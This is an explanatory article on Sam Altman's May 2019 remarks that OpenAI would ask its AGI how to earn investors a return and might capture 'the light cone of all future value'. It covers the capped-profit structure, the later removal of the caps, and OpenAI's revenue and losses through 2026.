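# Sam Altman's 2019 remarks that OpenAI would ask its AGI how to make a return

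## What Altman said in May 2019

In an interview before a live audience in May 2019, Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, made two remarks that writers were still quoting in 2025. He said that OpenAI had no revenue and no plan for any, and that it had told its investors it would first build a generally intelligent machine and then ask the machine how to earn them a return. He also said that if the machine worked, OpenAI could perhaps capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that he thought it would be wrong for one group of investors to have that.

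### OpenAI in the spring of 2019

Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. According to the speaker's biography in STVP's *The Possibilities of AI*, a talk at Stanford University, Altman was also president of Y Combinator, a programme that funds and coaches start-ups, from 2014 to 2019. That job included judging whether a start-up could ever make money, which makes Altman's answer about revenue odder than it would be from a career scientist.

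As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised $130.5 million from donors, according to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter in which legal scholars, former OpenAI employees and others opposed a later reorganisation of the company. That was too little for the founders' new plans. On March 11, 2019, two months before the interview, OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, which could take money from investors but remained under the control of the nonprofit's board. The company said it created the arm because the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, and it expected to need "billions of dollars in upcoming years" for computing, staff and supercomputers. The first investors included Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, who sat on the nonprofit's board.

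OpenAI LP employed around 100 people, who worked on AI capabilities, safety and policy. They had research results in robotics, language and reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding it for success). The company had no product on sale and intended for the time being to concentrate on "new AI technologies, not commercial products".

The technology OpenAI wanted most was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its Charter, the company's published statement of principles, defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other people use the term for a machine that can learn anything a person can, or that thinks as a person does. OpenAI's definition depends on how well a system does economically valuable work, not on whether it is conscious or thinks like a human. An AGI in this sense would probably be better than its owners at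 working out how a company could make money.

### The question about revenue

Connie Loizos, a technology journalist, interviewed Altman at a live event for StrictlyVC, a newsletter about venture capital. The fullest account of the exchange in print is in *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. "OpenAI is so amorphous," Loizos began. "But it is a business." She suggested two ordinary ways it might make money, licensing its technology or adapting its algorithms for paying clients, and asked, "How is it going to work?"

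Altman chose neither option and said the honest answer was that "we have no idea". OpenAI had "never made any revenue", had "no current plans to make revenue" and did not know how it might do so. In the remark that made the interview famous, he said OpenAI had made "a soft promise to investors" that "once we've built this sort of generally ...", the company would ask it "to figure out a way to generate an investment return for you".

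The audience laughed. Altman conceded that the plan sounded "like an episode of Silicon Valley", the television comedy about start-ups. He said it was all right to laugh, "but it is what I actually believe is gonna happen."

That last sentence rules out reading the whole thing as a joke, as does OpenAI's announcement from two months earlier. OpenAI wrote there that its structure left it free to choose how to create a return in the long term, and that it hoped "to figure that out only once we've created safe AGI". In both cases, AGI would come first and the business model afterwards. On stage, Altman added that the AGI itself would figure out how to make a return, a task OpenAI had given itself in the announcement.

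A "soft" promise is an informal assurance that an investor cannot enforce, and Altman did not describe this one as a term of any contract. In the answer as Merchant quotes it, he also did not name an investor who had received the promise or say how any of them had responded. The answer is evidence of what Altman said OpenAI had told its backers, which is weaker than evidence of what those backers relied on when they invested.

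Altman could have "no idea" how OpenAI would earn money and still believe he knew what was going to happen, because he expected AGI to provide the answer without knowing what that answer would be. If one grants OpenAI's definition of AGI, this belief is hardly bold. A machine that outperforms people at most economically valuable work could presumably cover its costs, if only by doing some of that work for a fee. Nearly all the risk was in the condition "once we've built". Loizos had asked how a business with no income was going to work, and that question applied most sharply to the years before AGI existed. Altman's answer didn't cover those years. OpenAI had no revenue and needed billions, so the money would have to come from investors willing to wait.

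### The light cone remark

The second remark came 45 minutes and 34 seconds into the recording. Not for Private Gain quotes it at length. Altman said "the problem with AGI specifically" was that if OpenAI succeeded, and if it tried to, it might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". He added that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

In physics, everything that people on Earth can ever influence, starting from today, lies inside a region called a light cone. A flash of light sent from Earth today will reach everything within one light-year after one year and everything within ten light-years after ten, and no message, ship or machine can get ahead of it. An action taken on Earth today can therefore affect a place at distance *d* only after a time *t* long enough that *d* ≤ *ct*, where *c* is the speed of light. On a drawing with time along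 one axis and distance along the other, the places and times that satisfy this condition form a cone with its tip at the here and now.

"All future value" in the light cone is then everything worth having that will ever exist in the part of the universe that anyone from here can reach. The total is enormous but probably not infinite. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argued that, unless present-day physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways, there is a limit to how much value human decisions can create, and that the speed of light puts a restrictive limit on economic growth in particular. If one ignores the expansion of the universe, the volume within reach after a time *t* is (4/3)π(*ct*)³, which grows with the cube of time. An economy that grows by a fixed percentage every year grows exponentially, which is eventually faster than any cube. Unless each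 cubic metre can hold ever more value, growth must eventually slow. Their paper appeared twenty months after the interview, so Altman cannot have taken the phrase from it, but it gives the phrase a fairly definite meaning.

Altman opened with the word "problem". An ordinary company hands its profits to its shareholders, which is tolerable for a software firm but not when the profits might amount to the value of the entire future. This was the reasoning behind the profit cap, the fixed limit on investors' returns that OpenAI had announced in March. If the quotation ended at "universe", it would read as a boast, or as a pitch telling investors that they may own a share of everything. Altman also qualified the claim about capturing that value with "if we're successful", "and we tried" and "maybe". The second of these presents it as something OpenAI could choose not to attempt.

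Even in full, the remark is a strange thing for a chief executive to say. Altman objected to "one group of investors" having the light cone, but he still supposed that one company of around 100 people might become able to capture it, and he did not say who should have the value instead. OpenAI had committed itself in its Charter to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and a single organisation holding all future value would concentrate power about as much as possible, whoever received the dividends. Readers who find the remark greedy have probably seen only half of it, but quoting it in full does not make it less grandiose.

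### The recording, its date and a line that Altman did not say

The primary source for both remarks is *Sam Altman in Conversation with StrictlyVC* (53:25), a video dated May 18, 2019. Such a date is normally the upload date, so the event took place that day or shortly before.

The open letter gives the wrong year for the light cone quotation. Its text labels the quotation "Sam Altman, 2020", but what appears to be the corresponding endnote cites an exact second in the StrictlyVC video of May 18, 2019. The endnote is more reliable because anyone can check it against the recording, and the label looks like a simple mistake. Readers who trust the label will think Altman made the two remarks a year apart, when he made them within the same hour, two months after announcing a company with capped returns. Both remarks were part of one account of how that company was supposed to work.

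It is also easy to date the conversation too late, because Loizos interviewed Altman again in January 2023. That same month someone reposted a blurb for the older conversation, so Lifeboat Foundation's *Sam Altman in conversation with StrictlyVC* (2023) carries a date almost four years too late. The blurb's wording shows that it is from the earlier period, since it presents Altman's move from Y Combinator to OpenAI as news and describes OpenAI as a "young outfit".

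The wording of the revenue answer is about as certain as that of a spoken remark can be. Matt Levine, a finance columnist at Bloomberg, also quotes it at length in *OpenAI Has a Business Plan* (Levine, 2025). His text matches Merchant's apart from a stray "that" and the punctuation, and it marks the audience's laughter at the same point. One difference in punctuation affects the meaning somewhat. Merchant puts the words from "once we've built" onward inside a second set of quotation marks, as though Altman were repeating what OpenAI had told investors. Levine does not, so the words read as Altman's summary. The "for you" at the end favours Merchant's version, since "you" can hardly mean Loizos or the audience. But quotation marks can't be heard in speech, and the difference is too slight to support an argument about what investors heard.

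Matching transcripts of the same video show only that both transcribers did their work well. Loizos, who was there in 2019, read the soft promise back to Altman almost word for word in the 2023 interview, transcribed in Hello AI Forum's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023), and recalled that "we all kind of laughed at this". Altman did not dispute the wording, and mentioned that someone had sent him the video a few weeks before.

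Levine, not Altman, wrote the snappier version also in circulation, "We will create God and then ask it for money." In *OpenAI Will Own Some Users (Correct)*, Levine (2025) sets out Altman's business model in three steps (build an artificial superintelligence, ask it how to make money, do that), gives the line about God, and adds "as I put it". The line is in neither Merchant's nor Levine's quotation of Altman, and Loizos did not include it when reading the promise back in 2023. AllMind AI's *OpenAI Has a Business Plan*, a machine-written summary of Levine's October column for investors, nevertheless presents it as something "famously articulated by Sam Altman in 2019". The summary is unreliable elsewhere too, tagging the column with the stock symbols of Apple, Microsoft and Google and then noting that the column does not discuss those companies.

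The paraphrase is funny and fairly close, but it leaves out the investors, whom Altman said OpenAI had promised that it would ask the machine to find them a return. It also makes the machine sound more powerful than Altman did. He spoke of "this sort of generally intelligent system", and OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most paid work, which is far short of omniscience. The machine in his answer about revenue is closer to an extremely good business adviser than to a deity. His remark about the light cone that day fits the word "God" better.

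## What the capped-profit documents promised investors

By the time Altman told an audience about OpenAI's soft promise to its investors, they had also signed written agreements. These capped how much each investor could receive, guaranteed no minimum return, and put OpenAI's mission ahead of paying investors anything.

### How OpenAI LP worked

A charity has no shares to sell, so it cannot offer investors a return or pay its staff in stock. Both were obstacles for OpenAI in 2019, when it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 lists $33.6 million in contributions to the nonprofit for 2019, only about a thirtieth of a billion, and $2.7 million for 2020. By then money could go to the partnership instead, so the drop does not show that donors had lost interest.

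An ordinary company could have raised the money, but its shareholders would have owned all the profits. OpenAI wrote in its March 11, 2019 announcement that it knew of no existing legal structure with the right balance, so it designed a hybrid. OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share the profits without running anything. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners. Each limited partner could receive returns up to a cap, and everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected that excess to be by far the larger part, writing that if it succeeded, it would "generate orders of magnitude more value than we'd owe" to investors and staff.

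All investors and employees signed an agreement that the partnership's obligation to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners and the mission might conflict, which OpenAI said included decisions about payouts. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise, even if investors got less or nothing.

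Putting the mission first was also meant to protect the nonprofit's tax exemption. In its tax return for 2021, OpenAI listed the steps it had taken to keep that exemption, including requiring a partnership agreement that gave its charitable purposes "priority" over "maximizing profits for the other participants".

### Warnings to investors

In its March announcement, OpenAI put off the question of returns until after safe AGI, as Altman did in his joke on stage. It also described the documents that investors and employees had to sign, which opened with "big purple boxes" of warnings.

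The fullest known wording is in the later operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC, the subsidiary OpenAI went on to use to raise money. In it, OpenAI warned investors that the company "may never make a profit" and was "under no obligation to do so". It could put all its cash back into research without owing them anything. OpenAI advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

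Lawyers write risk warnings to prevent lawsuits, so a statement that a start-up may never make a profit is poor evidence that its founders expect none. The agreement's line about money is unusual because it describes a risk that comes with success. OpenAI might build AGI and become enormously valuable, and AGI might work out how to produce a return, as Altman had told his audience it would, but investors might then find that wealth no longer bought them much.

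Both statements assume that AGI would change the economy too much for anyone to write the business plan in advance. Under the operating agreement, OpenAI had no duty to make a profit, even if its AGI suggested a way to make one. An investor who had heard only Altman's answer might have thought that OpenAI had at least committed to trying for a return.

### The arithmetic of the cap

OpenAI capped the returns of its first round of investors at 100 times what they put in. An investor who put in $100 million could therefore receive at most $10 billion. If OpenAI eventually has $1 trillion to distribute, that is 1% of the total. If it has only $10 billion, the cap has no effect, because the investor would have to receive all of it just to reach the cap.

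In practice an investor owns only part of a company, so the company must distribute even more before the cap takes effect. Let *I* be the amount invested, *m* the multiple, *s* the share of distributions that the investor would get without a cap, and *V* the total that the company distributes. The investor receives the smaller of *sV* and *mI*, so the cap reduces the payout only when *V* > *mI*/*s*. If the investor in the example has a 10% share, this threshold is $100 billion.

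| Total distributed | 10% share without a cap | Payout with the cap | Excess to the nonprofit | Investor's part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 | 10% |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $0 | 10% |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion | $90 billion | 1% |
| $100 trillion | $10 trillion | $10 billion | $9.99 trillion | 0.01% |

Up to $100 billion, the capped investor gets the same return as an ordinary shareholder. Beyond that, the ordinary shareholder still gets a tenth of the total, while the capped investor's share of the total shrinks towards zero.

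If OpenAI captured all future value, as in Altman's light cone remark, an investor with an uncapped 10% stake would own a tenth of it. With the cap, the same investor would receive at most $10 billion, a negligible fraction of that value. The cap would not reduce investors' returns in any outcome normal for a business, because a hundredfold return requires growth of about 58% a year even over ten years.

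In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger thezvi discusses a scenario in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. Microsoft, by then its largest outside investor, would get less than 1% of that under its cap, and nearly all the rest would go to the nonprofit. Thezvi adds, fairly, that nobody could base a valuation on such a projection, but a cap as high as 100 times the investment has little purpose outside such scenarios.

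OpenAI called the cap of 100 times an investor's money "commensurate with the risks in front of us". As a rough calculation, if an investor expects OpenAI to pay either the full cap or nothing, a cap of 100 times breaks even on average when the chance of success is 1%. With a cap of nine times, the chance must be at least one in nine. A high first cap therefore suits investors who think failure is very likely. It makes sense to lower the cap for later investors as the risk falls, and OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected to do so.

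The size of the multiple also determines whether a cap limits profit in practice. Elon Musk, who left the nonprofit's board in 2018, later sued over OpenAI's turn to profit. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer reminded Musk at the 2026 trial of his earlier testimony that capped investor profits were compatible with OpenAI's nonprofit commitments. "It depends on how high the cap is," Musk replied. He was right about the arithmetic, since a multiple of one million would let the investor in the example collect $100 trillion.

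The legal scholar Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that a cap makes investors less inclined to push a company towards profit. Large technology companies often invest in start-ups to get early access to technology or to create demand for their own products, and a cap on returns does not limit those benefits. Investors with little left to gain from growth may also resist giving up money now for later benefits, which safety work often requires. These are good reasons not to rely on a cap to change how a company behaves. They do not affect the cap's other function, which Altman talked about in 2019, of deciding who gets the money after an extreme success.

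### From 100 times to no cap

OpenAI's often-quoted profit cap of 100 times the investment applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated the multiple with each investor in advance. Weiss repeats a press rumour that Microsoft accepted a cap of 20 times the $1 billion it invested in 2019, though others have put Microsoft's cap at 100 times. In 2021 Altman said the cap was "single digits now", apparently meaning the cap for new investors.

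According to press reports in 2023, the caps would reverse direction and rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI had not announced. If the increases compound, a cap doubles in just under four years and grows about sixfold in ten, from 20 to about 124, for example. An investor whose stake was below the cap and grew by less than 20% a year would never reach it. The caps would have stayed in the contracts but become less and less likely to limit returns.

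Investors in OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round of 2024 made their investment contingent on the company removing the profit cap within two years, according to a Reuters report cited by Weiss. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, and to give the nonprofit shares instead of full control. After public opposition and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI (2025) announced on May 5 that the nonprofit would keep control, but the caps would still be removed. In a letter to employees, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in "a world of many great AGI companies", and that OpenAI would move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has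 stock".

OpenAI did not state that assumption in the 2019 announcement, and its offer to merge with another organisation shows that it expected rivals. But the assumption fits the light cone remark, because a company can capture all future value only if no competitor takes a large part of it. If several strong companies compete, prices fall and the profits are spread among them, so investors will probably never reach the cap of 100 times their investment.

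Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, a newsletter article from the day of the announcement, points out that if nobody expects OpenAI to make trillions, the caps are irrelevant and investors would have no reason to press for their removal. Investors reportedly did press for it, so they must have thought there was some real chance of reaching the caps.

This is a good reply to Altman, but it doesn't show that investors expected OpenAI to dominate. Later caps were much lower, so investors would reach them sooner. Someone who invested when the company was worth $150 billion, with a cap of five times their investment, would reach it at $750 billion, ignoring the effect of new shares. A company can be worth that much and still have strong competitors. The 100-times cap was a safeguard against a few people owning the future, but a five-times cap would have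 limited ordinary success, so an investor could object to it whether or not they expected OpenAI to dominate.

### What replaced the caps

OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation holds 26%, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees hold 47%. All of them hold the same type of stock, which "participates proportionally" in any gain. It is hard to see how such stock could also stop paying at a fixed multiple. Weiss says more cautiously that the arrangement could suggest a rollback of the caps, and notes a complaint that OpenAI had not disclosed the caps' details.

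The Foundation exchanged its claim on the profits above the cap for a fixed 26% share, and whether it gained depends on how much OpenAI eventually distributes. Suppose for simplicity that all the capped claims came to $1 trillion and that the Foundation would have received only what was left over. If OpenAI distributes $1 trillion, the Foundation would have received nothing under the old arrangement and gets $260 billion under the new one. If OpenAI distributes $10 trillion, the Foundation would have received $9 trillion and now gets $2.6 trillion. The Foundation is better off under the new arrangement if distributions total less than about $1.35 trillion, and much worse off in the extreme outcomes for which OpenAI had designed the cap.

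Part of the old idea survives in a warrant, which gives the Foundation the right to receive more shares later. The Foundation gets these shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 17% a year, and it gets more of them the further the price exceeds that target. OpenAI describes the extra equity as "significant" but gives no amount. At the October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, a tenfold rise would make the company worth $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same.

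The promise investors had accepted in 2019, that the mission came before their interests on every matter, also became narrower. In a follow-up letter in May 2025, Not For Private Gain warned that directors of a public benefit corporation do not by default have the primary duty to the charitable mission that OpenAI's existing operating agreement required. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed the day before the change, addresses part of this concern. On safety and security, the new company's board must consider only the mission and may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders". On other matters, the directors can also weigh shareholders' interests. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it must approve any change to the mission.

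### Altman on a single dominant AI in 2026

Altman has since said more about the assumption behind the caps in an interview with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Cheeky Pint (2026) published it on October 29, 2026, as *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the interview, Altman would rather have "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than one AI with an IQ of a trillion. He had worried that AI would tend towards one centralised mind, but now finds it more promising to have many AIs that check and compete with one another, much as people do.

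This view about how many AIs there should be doesn't address how many people should own the proceeds, which was the concern behind the caps. A trillion AIs could all belong to one company, whose shareholders would then be in the position that Altman called unacceptable in 2019.

Earlier that month, Altman had discussed dominance by a single company at a staff meeting. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, he described three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, including one in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that he opposed this outcome and preferred an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind its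 competitors. The Information's sources were two unnamed people who knew what was said at the meeting. If they are right, Altman still thought a single dominant company was possible enough to argue against, 17 months after he had given "many great AGI companies" as the reason for removing the caps.

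## How OpenAI came to earn money

Altman told Loizos that OpenAI had no plan for revenue, that it would have none until it had built AGI, that the AGI would work out how to make a return, and that investors would receive that return. Within two months OpenAI had agreed to license its technology, and less than a year after that it launched a commercial product. By late 2026 it was earning more than $3 billion a month and spending about twice that.

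### Microsoft's billion and the first product

On July 22, 2019, Microsoft (2019) announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI, nearly eight times what the nonprofit had raised from donors. According to KTVU's *Microsoft to invest $1 billion in OpenAI* (2019), OpenAI would license its AI to Microsoft, and Microsoft would be OpenAI's "preferred partner" for commercializing new technologies and its only cloud provider. Licensing was one of the two ways of making money Loizos had suggested in May.

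A deal of this size usually takes months to negotiate, so Altman may well have known of Microsoft's interest when he said on stage in May that OpenAI had no current plans to make revenue. But even in October 2019, the licence was only an option to earn money, without prices or a product. *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that month that Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology in its own products if OpenAI chose to license some of it. Altman's statement was therefore defensible when he made it, though it soon stopped being true.

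At the same conference, Altman said OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably". He added that Microsoft's billion was cash rather than credits for its cloud service, Azure. Some of that cash would presumably return to Microsoft, since Brockman said OpenAI would run its AI projects "exclusively" on Azure.

Revenue from customers came next. On June 11, 2020, OpenAI released an API (application programming interface) that let other companies' software send text to OpenAI's models and get a continuation back (OpenAI, 2020). *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020) called it the company's first commercial product. The models included GPT-3, OpenAI's newest text generator. Access was free for the first two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to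 Microsoft that September.

GPT-3 could write fluent English, but it did not outperform people at most economically valuable work. Altman's claim that revenue would wait for AGI had therefore proved wrong about a year after he made it. OpenAI released the API commercially partly to fund its other research, according to ITPro's *OpenAI launches language tool once deemed 'too dangerous to make public'*. A much weaker system was thus helping to pay for the work on AGI, which reversed the order OpenAI had planned.

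### Altman's later accounts

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and had a million users within five days. In December Altman wrote on Twitter that he would "have to monetize it somehow at some point" (Bove, 2023, *OpenAI founder Sam Altman says he can imagine ways that ChatGPT*). In early February 2023 OpenAI announced a trial of a monthly subscription. Three and a half years after the interview, the company was still releasing its technology before looking for revenue from it.

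Loizos read the soft promise back to Altman in January 2023, after the tweet and before the subscription. According to Video Highlight's *StrictlyVC in conversation with Sam Altman, part two (OpenAI)*, he replied that OpenAI had released its technology through an API, though it was deeply imperfect, and other people had figured out ways to use it. The text is a machine-made summary that misspells ChatGPT as "Cha GPT", so it is reliable only for the gist of what Altman said.

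The gist does fit what OpenAI wrote in 2020, when it invited developers to try the API on "virtually any English language task" and to help it "explore the strengths and limits of this technology". This wording suggests that OpenAI did not yet know what its product was for. It was in effect asking outside developers the question it had planned to ask an AGI, and they answered it much sooner. On this account, Altman was right in 2019 that OpenAI did not know how it would make money, but wrong that an AGI would be the one to work it out.

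He returned to the subject in June 2025, in a conversation with Garry Tan, the chief executive of Y Combinator. According to the transcript in The Singju Post's *The Future of OpenAI, ChatGPT's Origins, and Building AI Hardware*, Altman recalled that OpenAI had "no ideas for products, no revenue" and no real idea that it would ever have any. He was describing the company's beginnings some ten years earlier, "way before the first language models that worked". His account is evidence that OpenAI started without a business plan, but it is little help in establishing what he had in mind in May 2019, when the company already had research results in language and was about to sign with Microsoft.

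### Revenue and losses

The press reports OpenAI's revenue in two ways, and the figures can differ by tens of billions of dollars. Booked revenue is what the company earned in a past period. Annualized revenue scales up a recent month or quarter to a full year, so it is much higher than booked revenue when a company is growing quickly. A company that earns $4 billion in its best month can report $48 billion in annualized revenue even if it earned $24 billion over the previous twelve months.

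The best figures for booked revenue come from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025. Zitron (2026) published them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* and wrote that the Financial Times had verified the documents. Zitron is openly pessimistic about OpenAI's finances, but his figures for 2025 agree with the newspaper's own totals, which Stan (2026) gives in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. For 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects quarterly results that OpenAI shared with investors.

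| Period | Booked revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | $8.78 billion | $2.37 |
| 2025 | $13.07 billion | $20.92 billion | $1.60 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion (adjusted) | $1.50 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) | $1.09 |

The adjusted losses exclude employees' stock compensation, which was $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese account of Wall Street Journal reporting. Including it brings the quarter's operating loss to $13.5 billion, or $1.35 for each dollar of revenue. This figure compares more fairly with the audited ones, and the improvement since 2025 looks much smaller when it is used.

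Most of OpenAI's spending goes to research. In 2025 it spent $7.5 billion on cost of revenue, mainly the cost of providing its services. That left about $5.6 billion of its revenue, while research and development cost $19.18 billion, more than OpenAI earned that year. OpenAI had warned investors that it might put all its cash back into research.

Zitron's headline figure for 2025 is a much larger net loss of $38.5 billion, mainly because of a $41.55 billion charge recorded in the year OpenAI restructured. The charge reflects changes in the value of certain investors' claims on the company. When such claims become more valuable, accountants count the increase as a loss to the company, although no cash leaves it, so a large part of OpenAI's record loss was a paper gain for its investors.

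Losses on this scale do not prove that an AI company needs AGI before it can turn a profit. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of only $567 million. The two companies count sales through partners differently, so their revenues are not strictly comparable, but this accounting difference cannot explain such a large difference in losses.

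OpenAI's annualized revenue was $5.5 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in June 2025, according to Fortune (2025). That autumn, a podcast host asked Altman how a company with reported revenue of $13 billion a year could make $1.4 trillion in spending commitments. Altman replied, "We're doing well more revenue than that" (Ma, 2025). Auditors later put OpenAI's revenue for all of 2025 at $13.07 billion, so Altman's reply can be right only if he meant annualized revenue, which was probably well above $13 billion by then. When the host suggested that OpenAI might reach $100 billion a year in 2028 or 2029, Altman suggested 2027.

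OpenAI's annualized revenue has since become harder to interpret. In October 2026 the company put it at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). The higher figure had reportedly counted sales through partners in full. Annualized revenue is also partly a forecast, because OpenAI adds its subscription income to a projection of how much customers will use its products (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

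At the end of November 2026 the figure was roughly $50 billion, unchanged for two months. That was about 20% below what OpenAI had expected internally, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The shortfall implies a target of around $62 billion. OpenAI also expected to use $45 billion in cash over the year. To reach $100 billion in 2027, it would have to double the November figure.

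### Has an AI worked out how OpenAI should make money?

OpenAI earns its money in ordinary ways. More than half of its income now comes from business customers, and consumers pay for subscriptions. In February 2026 ChatGPT began to show advertisements, which Altman had once called a "last resort".

There is little public evidence that OpenAI lets its models make business decisions, and the most direct statements are Altman's remarks about the future. In October 2025 he told the economist Tyler Cowen that it would be shameful if OpenAI were not "the first big company run by an AI CEO" (transcript of *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler). When Cowen suggested that AI might run parts of the company, perhaps the finance department, Altman replied, "No, the whole thing." He called this a "thought experiment" that helped him design the organisation,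 and said an AI would clearly do his job better "someday". He thought AI might run most of one substantial division within a "small single-digit number of years".

His account of how OpenAI worked at the time was more modest. When Cowen asked what an advertisement in ChatGPT would look like, Altman said he had no idea and left the decision to the executive in charge of products, saying "I'm sure she'll figure it out." OpenAI brought in human experts when it needed to understand a country where it might build data centres, and Altman did not expect GPT-6, then unreleased, to replace them. He said the company was "very far" from replacing its own office software with AI agents, though he blamed a lack of effort more than weak models. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so its practice may have changed.

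Some OpenAI employees have surely asked ChatGPT for advice about prices or marketing, but that would hardly fulfil the 2019 plan. Good evidence that OpenAI had carried out the plan would be a product or line of business that the company adopted on a model's recommendation. A chief executive's thought experiment is much weaker evidence, even when he means it seriously.

But Altman has not given up the larger idea. He told Cowen that he was "certain" ChatGPT and hotel bookings were not the best way for OpenAI to make money. He wanted to "discover new science and figure out a way to monetize that", and expected such discoveries to earn the most eventually. In this version, AI makes the valuable discovery, but OpenAI still has to find a way to sell it. He also hoped to give everyone access to a superintelligence, after which "you all figure out how the world gets way better". Similarly, outsiders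 had found the uses for OpenAI's API.

### What investors have received

Investors' stakes in OpenAI have become far more valuable. OpenAI was on track for a valuation of $29 billion in early 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion, and it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion in early 2026. The company's valuation rose about 29-fold, but each early investor's stake gained less because OpenAI kept issuing stakes to new investors. By November 2026 it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). In December, Forlini reported that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion round, even after lowering both the amount and the valuation it sought.

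When OpenAI's valuation rises, investors can turn that gain into cash only through a payment from the company, which has no operating profit to distribute, or by selling their shares. An early investor who sells at the right time could make an excellent return even if OpenAI never builds AGI or earns a profit. The buyer would then need OpenAI to justify the price, and would be waiting for the return Altman had promised the seller.

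Microsoft receives cash from OpenAI, but mostly as a supplier. Zitron puts OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft at $17.2 billion in 2025, which is more than OpenAI's revenue that year. He describes these as payments for services and thinks the largest part was for training models. Microsoft has to build and run data centres to earn that money, so not all of it counts as a return on its investment.

A stock-market listing would make it much easier for investors to sell. On June 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that it had submitted the paperwork for one. An S-1 describes a company's business and finances to future shareholders. When a company submits it confidentially, regulators review it before the public can see it, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026) explains. Investors therefore learned almost nothing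 from the announcement about when or how they might be repaid. It contained no financial figures, and OpenAI wrote that a listing "may be a while" because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. OpenAI has since postponed the listing until 2027.

In an interview that Vanity Fair published in October 2026, Altman said he believed that OpenAI's mission and strong returns were compatible, that the mission would come first if they conflicted, and that patient investors would be happy over time (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). OpenAI was also prepared to grow its revenue more slowly than it could. Asked what would happen if OpenAI missed its profit targets and the share price fell, he said, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know." Altman would lose little, since he owns no OpenAI shares directly and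 has only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old Y Combinator investment.

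## What critics and defenders have argued

Critics who quote Altman's soft promise mostly want to show that OpenAI had no business model in 2019. The legal scholars and former employees who quoted his light cone remark in 2025 wanted to stop OpenAI from loosening its nonprofit's control of the company. Some commentators, and at times Altman himself, have also questioned assumptions behind both remarks, including the idea that money would still matter after AGI.

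### Was it a business model?

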